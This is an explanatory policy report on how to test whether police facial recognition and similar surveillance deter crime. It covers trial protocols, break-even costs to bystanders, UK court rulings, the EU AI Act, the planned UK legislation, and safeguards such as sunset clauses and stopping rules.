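| When crime falls | Once offenders notice the equipment | Gradually, as arrests add up | When extra officers arrive |
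| Same officers, no equipment | Less of a fall | Less of a fall | The same fall |
| Same officers, equipment switched off | The same fall, at least at first | Less of a fall | The same fall |
| Perceived risk | Higher near the equipment | May not change | Higher near the officers |

Suppose a system leads to ten arrests a month, and each puts someone who commits two offences a month in custody for three months. On average, five of these people are in custody during the first month, which prevents about ten offences. From the fourth month, about 30 are in custody, which prevents about 60 offences a month. A fall in offences that reaches full size in the first week must therefore have some cause other than custody. But a gradual fall could still be due to deterrence, if offenders learn about the system from friends who get arrested.

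Another check is to compare offences the system can detect with offences it can't. A plate reader may help police find a stolen car, but it can't identify someone who rides off on a stolen bicycle. If both kinds of theft fall by 15%, patrols or a general decline are more likely explanations than the plate reader. This check is imperfect because thieves may not know what the camera can do, so it could deter bicycle theft too.

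#### Asking people about the risk

The most direct evidence would come from asking potential offenders what they believe. Interviewers could ask, "If someone stole a phone on this street tonight, how likely is it that police would catch them, from 0 to 100?" They could then ask about a similar street without cameras. If people give the same answer for both, the cameras are probably not deterring them.

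Such a survey can be fairly small. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average from 15 to 20. But a higher average may not prevent any crime, because people are deterred only when their estimate passes their personal threshold. An average rise of five points could mean that everyone raised their estimate by five points or that a quarter of people raised theirs by 20, and these could have very different effects on crime. Researchers should therefore publish the full distribution of answers.

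Interviews with people arrested for recent thefts near the cameras reach only people the cameras failed to deter, so researchers should also interview people on probation, people who used to offend and young people in contact with youth services. Before mentioning the cameras, interviewers should ask what security measures people had noticed in the area. Some people will lie or misjudge their own motives, so interviews are better for explaining a fall in crime than for proving that one happened. If crime fell but hardly any potential offenders knew about the system, deterrence is unlikely to be the cause.

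### Crimes that nobody records

Recorded crime can move in the opposite direction from actual crime. Suppose a town centre has 1,000 offences a year and police record 40% of them, or 400. Cameras then prevent 100 offences, but operators spot some fights that nobody would have reported, so police record 45% of the remaining 900. Recorded crime rises to 405, even though actual crime has fallen by a tenth.

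The opposite can happen too if residents stop calling the police, as they may have done in Kansas City after the gunshot detectors arrived.

Researchers can reduce this problem by separating offences that victims reported from those that operators or officers discovered. They can also use records that do not depend on the police. Alexandrie describes an experiment in which shop staff's reports of razor blade theft fell by 73% after shops installed cameras. In a study of football stadiums, referees' reports of spectators throwing objects onto the pitch fell by 65%. Hospital records of assault injuries could serve the same purpose in a town centre.

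Surveys of victims are the usual alternative to police records, and Farrington and colleagues used both. But surveys need to be very large to detect small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of people who are victims from 10% to 9%, researchers would have to interview about 13,500 people in each group. A smaller survey is more useful for checking whether victims have become much more or less likely to call the police.

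Researchers also need to count visitors. Farrington and colleagues point out that cameras may attract more people to an area, adding potential witnesses, or drive away people who dislike being watched. If the number of visitors falls by 10% and crime falls by 10% as a result, each remaining visitor is no safer.

### Measuring the effect on bystanders

A trial that randomises cameras can measure harm to bystanders with the same comparison it uses to measure deterrence. *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (Yeung and Li, 2025) examined police trials of facial recognition in Europe. Yeung said that earlier trials had "failed to take into account the socio-technical impacts", according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. Taking those impacts into account means studying what officers and the public do around the cameras,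 as well as how accurately the software matches faces.

Complaints are a poor measure of harm. Western Australia's cameras raised nine incorrect alerts, and each led officers to approach someone. Police Commissioner Col Blanch said, "No one was arrested. No one made a complaint." But people may not know how to complain or may not want more contact with the police. The force could have asked an independent interviewer to contact all nine. A trial this size can show that mistaken stops are rare, but nine interviews would be too few to show that they are harmless. Even if all nine people said the stop did not bother them, up to 28% of such stops could still cause distress.

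The force put its error rate at 0.00065% of faces scanned, but the same nine mistakes were about 3% of alerts. Researchers should publish both rates, along with the number of people officers stopped without an alert, since a deployment may increase those stops. If the deployment takes officers from other duties, the trial should record how long emergency callers elsewhere in town wait. Randomly assigning weeks to be "on" or "off" makes these comparisons fair, because weather, holidays and events should affect both kinds of week about equally.

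### A protocol for a town centre

Suppose a police force wants to know whether live facial recognition cuts crime in a town centre with 20 victim-reported offences a week. A two-year trial there with three conditions would give each condition about 35 weeks. Even if researchers used every week, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 19%, and would be more likely to miss a smaller one. The force therefore recruits five similar towns.

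1. **Prediction.** Before the trial, the force publishes its claim that working cameras reduce victim-reported theft, robbery and assault by at least 10%. It names this as the main outcome and publishes the analysis plan.
2. **Conditions.** Every four weeks, a lottery assigns two towns to each of three conditions: officers with a plain van, the same number of officers with a camera van and signs but the cameras off, and the same with the cameras on. The signs in both camera conditions say that facial recognition operates at randomly chosen times.
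3. **Patrols.** Officers work eight hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday, when 40% of offences take place. Their radios record where they go. To cut the weekly total by 10%, the cameras would have to prevent a quarter of the crime during those hours or have effects that last after officers leave.
4. **Crime.** Analysts who do not know the schedule count offences in each centre and in the places where offenders would most likely go instead. They leave out the first week after each change. This leaves about 3,100 offences per condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, even if the variance is twice that of the simple model.
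5. **Perceived risk.** Interviewers question about 400 potential offenders in each condition, including people who have not recently been arrested.
6. **Bystanders.** Researchers count visitors, stops, searches and false alerts, and record waiting times for emergency calls. An independent interviewer contacts everyone whom officers stop by mistake. The force sets limits in advance and pauses the trial if it exceeds them.
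7. **Analysis.** The difference between the plain van and the switched-off cameras estimates deterrence by appearance. The difference between cameras off and on estimates what the working software adds, though it misses some of the benefit of arrests because people stay in custody after the conditions change. Four other towns with no deployments show whether crime was falling anyway.
8. **Publication.** The force releases the results with confidence intervals by a fixed date, whatever they are, and does not extend the deployment before then.

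## When does uncertain deterrence justify the cost to bystanders?

Even a careful trial of a police force's cameras can produce an estimate that ranges from no effect to a 20% fall in crime. To decide whether to keep the cameras, the force needs to know how many crimes they would have to prevent to justify their cost and the burden on bystanders.

### A break-even rule

The number of crimes that a system has to prevent is

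crimes = (C + n × s + f × t) / v

where C is the operating cost, n the number of people scanned, s the cost of a scan to the person scanned, f the number of false stops, t the cost of each false stop, and v the social cost of one crime.

London's railway trial cost about £320,000 and scanned about 500,000 faces. If a crime costs society £5,000 and being scanned costs each person the equivalent of 10p, the total cost is £370,000 and the cameras have to prevent 74 crimes to break even. At £1 per scan, the total is £820,000 and they have to prevent 164 crimes, or about nine at each of the 18 deployments. False stops would hardly change these figures because the trial raised only one false alert.

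The £5,000 and the cost per scan are both assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Cost per scan | If a crime costs £1,000 | If a crime costs £5,000 | If a crime costs £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 320 crimes | 64 crimes | 16 crimes |
| 10p | 370 crimes | 74 crimes | 19 crimes |
| £1 | 820 crimes | 164 crimes | 41 crimes |

To estimate the social cost of a crime, researchers can add up lost property, medical care, missed work, police and court time, and some value for pain and fear. The average cost used to judge cameras should cover only the types of crime they prevent. In Stockholm's subway, cameras reduced pickpocketing but had no clear effect on assaults, so an average for all crime would have overstated their value.

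The cost of a scan is harder to estimate because nobody buys or sells one. Researchers could ask people how much they would pay to avoid a scan, or how much they would want in return for accepting one. The second question usually produces much higher answers. Researchers could also watch what people do. If one passer-by in 50 takes a five-minute detour to avoid the cameras, and those people value their time at £12 an hour, a scan costs each of them at least £1. The average across all passers-by is then at least 2p, but researchers still would not know how much the other 49 mind. Some of those who take the detour may also be wanted by police.

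A single figure for the harm per scan doesn't show how that harm is distributed. A few people may bear most of it, such as a patient who puts off a visit to a clinic. The harm per scan may also rise as the network grows and covers more of people's daily routes, so a fixed figure would become too low.

Some stops lead to no arrest even though police stopped the person they were looking for. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) reports that 0.6% of live facial recognition alerts in 2025 were false identifications and 46% led to arrests. More than 500 of every 1,000 alerts therefore apparently identified the right person but led to no arrest. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police stopped 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven. The other 79 were not bystanders, because police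 were looking for them, but being stopped may still have harmed them, and a full calculation would include any such harm.

Benefits other than prevented crime would also count. The Metropolitan Police estimate that staff costs per arrest are up to 25% lower with live facial recognition than with traditional tactics. If that is right, a force could subtract the saving from its operating cost. The railway trial had no saving of this kind, because its cameras led to no arrests.

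The same rule applies to other systems if its terms are redefined. For a gunshot detector, n would be the number of emergency callers who wait longer, and s would be the average harm from the delay.

If the Croydon pilot also cost £320,000, and each of its 470,000 scans counts as a £1 cost, it would have had to prevent 158 crimes to be worthwhile. That is just under 5% of the roughly 3,300 crimes recorded in the same months a year earlier. The reported fall was 10.5%, so the pilot would have been easily worthwhile if the cameras caused the whole fall, but not if they caused only a quarter of it. Even a good evaluation of Croydon alone might be too imprecise to settle whether the pilot was worthwhile.

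### Who should bear the doubt?

Someone who judges cameras only by costs and benefits does not need proof that they work. If the cameras are equally likely to prevent 200 crimes or none, the expected number prevented is 100. That is enough to justify them if each scan costs 10p, but not if it costs £1.

This approach forces people to state what they think a scan costs, but authorities can leave out whatever is hard to value. In its appraisal of a new facial recognition law, the Home Office put no monetary value on the law's benefits or on privacy. Its central estimate was a net loss of £0.5 million, which covers only the cost of a team to set up a new oversight body and officers' time to read the guidance.

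Adding up costs and benefits also ignores who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. A system could pass the test even if everyone stopped lived in one neighbourhood and most of the benefit went to shopkeepers in another.

#### Rights and small losses

Many opponents of facial recognition hold that privacy is a right, which the state may not take from thousands of people for a modest gain in safety. The strictest form of this view would forbid scanning a station to find a kidnapped child, and few people would accept that. A more moderate version allows scanning only for serious enough purposes, such as preventing murder but not shoplifting. Its advantage is that police can't justify scanning everyone by adding up many minor thefts.

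But refusing to add up small effects can also support using the cameras. If each scan counts as a 10p loss to a passer-by, 50,000 scans equal one £5,000 robbery, but the person robbed loses far more than any one passer-by. If the larger individual loss should come first, preventing the robbery takes priority however many people the cameras scan. The rights objection is therefore stronger when it concerns serious harm to individuals, such as an armed stop or an arrest for someone else's crime. It is also stronger if the cameras may not prevent any robberies, because there may then be no victim's loss to weigh against the scans.

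#### Precaution and its price

A precautionary approach would require the police, or whoever else wants to deploy a system, to show that it works. This is reasonable because police choose where and when to use the cameras and hold most of the data, while passers-by often cannot avoid a scan without giving up a journey. Cameras are also hard to remove once officers and shopkeepers rely on them.

A reasonable standard of proof would rise with the burden that cameras place on the public. Using a camera van for an afternoon might need only a plausible case, while a permanent network should need controlled evidence that it probably prevents more crimes than the break-even number. Requiring a statistically significant result from a single town would be too strict, because a police force would usually have to reject cameras that really cut crime by 10%.

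Supporters of the cameras can reply that waiting for proof also leaves victims. If a system would prevent 25 crimes a month, a year's delay means 300 more crimes. This is a serious objection, but it depends on the system working, which is the point in dispute, and the same reasoning would justify buying any untested device. The money could instead pay for extra patrols at high-crime spots, which have much better evidence behind them. If a force spends its budget on ineffective cameras, people may become victims of crimes that those patrols might have prevented.

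#### The value of a time-limited trial

A trial can meet both concerns if its result affects the decision. Suppose cameras cost the equivalent of 164 crimes a year, including the cost to bystanders, and have a 40% chance of preventing 300 crimes a year and a 60% chance of preventing none. Their expected effect is to prevent 120 crimes a year, which is 44 too few to justify their cost.

The table compares five policies over five years. In the trials, the force uses the cameras for one year and keeps them for another four only if it concludes that they work. In the last two rows, the force accepts a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that useless cameras work.

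| Policy | Expected net benefit, in crimes |
|---|---|
| Never use the cameras | 0 |
| Use them for five years without a test | −220 |
| Run a trial that always gives the right answer | +174 |
| Run a trial that detects a real effect 80% of the time | About +120 |
| Run a trial that detects a real effect 20% of the time | About −10 |

The first year of a trial loses 44 crimes' worth of benefit on average, but a good trial more than makes up for this by showing whether to continue. A weak trial is worse than doing nothing, because the force takes the first-year loss and usually learns too little to justify using the cameras afterwards. If the force would keep the cameras whatever the result, the trial is no better than using them for five years without a test.

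A trial still imposes scans and mistaken stops on people who never agreed to take part. This is easier to justify if the trial is short, publicly announced and large enough to show whether the deterrent works.

### What the courts decided

In Britain, the main legal challenges to police facial recognition have relied on the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life. Public authorities may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as preventing crime.

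These are separate requirements. The first, often called legality, means that police need published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The second means that the interference must be proportionate. British courts ask four questions to decide this:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
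4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between individual rights and the interests of the community?

Evidence about deterrence matters for the last three questions. For example, if the same officers would deter just as much crime without cameras, police can't answer the third question well by citing deterrence.

#### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in the city. In 2019 the High Court ruled for the police. It found that scanning a face interferes with private life, even if the system discards the data almost at once, but that the interference was lawful and proportionate.

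In 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on legality. The force's policies set no criteria for where officers could use the cameras, and they allowed the watchlist to include anyone "where intelligence is required". The court also found that the force had not done enough to check its software for racial and sex bias.

Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on Bridges negligible. It treated the question as one of "judgment not multiplication" and held that the effect did not carry more weight because other people were similarly affected (summarised in a later judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

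The break-even rule, by contrast, multiplies the cost of a scan by the number of people scanned. The court's approach makes sense when one person sues over an interference with his own rights, but it is a poor guide for a police force deciding whether to scan half a million people, especially if the force counts the benefits to everyone. Under the Metropolitan Police's own policy, the more people whose rights a deployment affects, the less likely officers should be to consider it proportionate.

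#### Thompson and Carlo

In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the facial recognition policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, whom police had stopped after the cameras mistook him for his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to use the technology and whom to look for.

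The policy allows live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in certain security operations, and where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of the local police area for its crime rate or for how fast its crime is rising.

By that definition, about a quarter of the places in each police area would always qualify on their crime rate, even if crime fell everywhere. Up to half could qualify if the places with the fastest-rising crime were different from those with the highest crime rates. Police can also use cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a qualifying place. But Holgate and Farbey held that a broad power is not necessarily arbitrary, and that the policy's rules limited officers' discretion enough.

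Choosing places where crime has just risen sharply also makes deterrence harder to judge, because of regression to the mean.

The ruling left several questions open. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached public bodies' duty to consider equality. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon because that would "involve speculation". According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the court also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how effective the technology was. It considered them unnecessary for deciding whether the policy was lawful.

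William Page of Birmingham Law School argues on the legal blog Inforrm that the legal analysis therefore remains incomplete. He reported that Thompson intended to appeal, but no appeal ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Neither case required police to prove that facial recognition reduces crime. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal allowed expected benefits to be weighed along with those already achieved. The issue did not arise in the London case. Police can therefore cite a court's finding that their policy is lawful, but not as a finding that the cameras are effective.

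#### Deterrence in London's policy

The London policy mentions deterrence as a possible benefit of facial recognition, but does not let police scan a shopping street for deterrence alone. At a hotspot, police may use the cameras only to locate people on the watchlist. In security operations, they may also use them to deter people who threaten public safety or important infrastructure from attending. A London commander who wanted cameras on a high street mainly for deterrence, as Blanch does in Western Australia, would have to justify them by the watchlisted people they might find.

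An officer must also refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method could achieve the same objective, and must compare the effectiveness of facial recognition with the alternatives. A controlled trial would make a similar comparison. But the policy lets officers use crime data, intelligence or "operational experience", without evidence from a trial, to show that a deployment would probably achieve its objective.

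### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for a few purposes in countries whose national law allows them. These purposes are searching for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, and looking for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

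General deterrence is not among these purposes, so a force could not scan a high street to deter thieves. It could not put an ordinary shoplifter on the watchlist either. London's policy, by contrast, allows hotspot watchlists to include people suspected of theft, fraud or immigration offences if these are among the main types of crime there.

On 4 November 2026, the UK government announced plans for a law that would let police use facial recognition only if officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". Its use would also have to be proportionate and based on intelligence.

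| | EU AI Act | Planned law for England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with exceptions | Permission with conditions |
| Whom police may seek | Certain victims, missing people, and people linked to serious crimes or threats | Wanted people who could be present |
| Approval of each use | A judge or independent authority, except in urgent cases | Not yet settled |
| General deterrence | Not a permitted purpose | Not enough alone, but the condition is easy to meet |

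The British condition would exclude very few busy places, because wanted people could be on almost any city street. Bridges had asked for a stricter rule, under which police would need a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people they sought were there. The courts held that the law did not require this, though Parliament could still change the law to require it.

The European rules may also be less strict than they look. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls their safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable", and advises Britain not to copy them. To approve a deployment, an authority must have objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate. This test applies to the particular search and does not require a study of whether facial recognition reduces crime.

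The British plan could require stronger evidence. In its consultation response, the government says that systems should be properly evaluated, based on sound science and continually reviewed, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The effect will depend on what counts as a proper evaluation. When it announced the plan, the Home Office repeated Croydon's 10.5% fall in crime as evidence of the technology's benefits, although there was no control area.

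A new watchdog would check compliance and could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether each technology works. If police forces judge their own systems, the requirement could change very little. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he published his statement in mid-November.

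Regulators already examine how police handle the data. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, made 107 recommendations after auditing five forces, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The regulator wants forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. Such audits can protect bystanders, but following the recommendations would not ensure that the cameras deter anyone.

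### Safeguards that can end a deployment

A sunset clause ends permission for a system on a fixed date unless a body outside the police renews it. Without one, cameras tend to stay by default. British Transport Police extended their trial after six months in which the cameras led to no arrests, and the Metropolitan Police announced more cameras before releasing a full evaluation of those in Croydon.

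In its 2025 appraisal, the Home Office sets no comparable deadline for the new law. It says it would wait at least three years before considering a review, and would measure success by the reactions of the public, police and others. Those reactions matter, but people can approve of a system even if it doesn't prevent any crime.

Permission to use the system should last long enough for a trial to test whether it works. Any contract for the equipment should end on the same date, because a police force that has paid for five years has a reason to keep the cameras regardless of the result. An evaluator who neither runs nor sells the system should publish the findings before the renewal decision. If the evaluation is late, permission should lapse, so that the force gains nothing by delaying it.

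#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results would pause or end a deployment. For example, a police force might expect one false alert per 250,000 faces scanned, the rate the Metropolitan Police reported for 2025. It would then expect two in 500,000 scans, and could agree to pause if there were six or more false alerts. The chance of a pause would be less than 2% if the expected rate is right, and about 81% if the true rate is four times as high.

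Some events should trigger a review immediately. One bystander held at gunpoint is enough to show that something has gone badly wrong.

A force can also stop because the benefit is too small. If the cameras have to prevent 164 crimes to break even and the upper end of the confidence interval is 100, there is little reason to continue. Evaluators should set the dates for these checks in advance. If they tested for a benefit every month for a year and stopped at the first significant result, useless cameras would appear to work about one time in five.

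#### Redress

Police should tell people when they have stopped them by mistake, explain what happened and give them an easy way to complain to someone outside the force. Thompson received a settlement from the Metropolitan Police only after he took them to court. A standard payment would be much simpler. The force reported 12 false alerts in 2025, so payments of £1,000 would have cost at most £12,000.

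Compensating someone who was misidentified does not prevent another mistake. If somebody closely resembles a person on the watchlist, police could attach a warning to that entry or require a higher match score for it. They would need the lookalike's consent to store a photograph for this purpose, because keeping an innocent person's face on file further reduces their privacy.

An independent watchdog could enforce all of these rules at a modest cost. The Home Office estimates that its proposed body would cost roughly £2.2 million to £7 million a year, and the bodies it would replace already cost the lower figure. At £5,000 per crime, even the largest increase, £4.8 million a year, would pay for itself if better oversight led to 960 fewer crimes a year, or about 22 for each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales.
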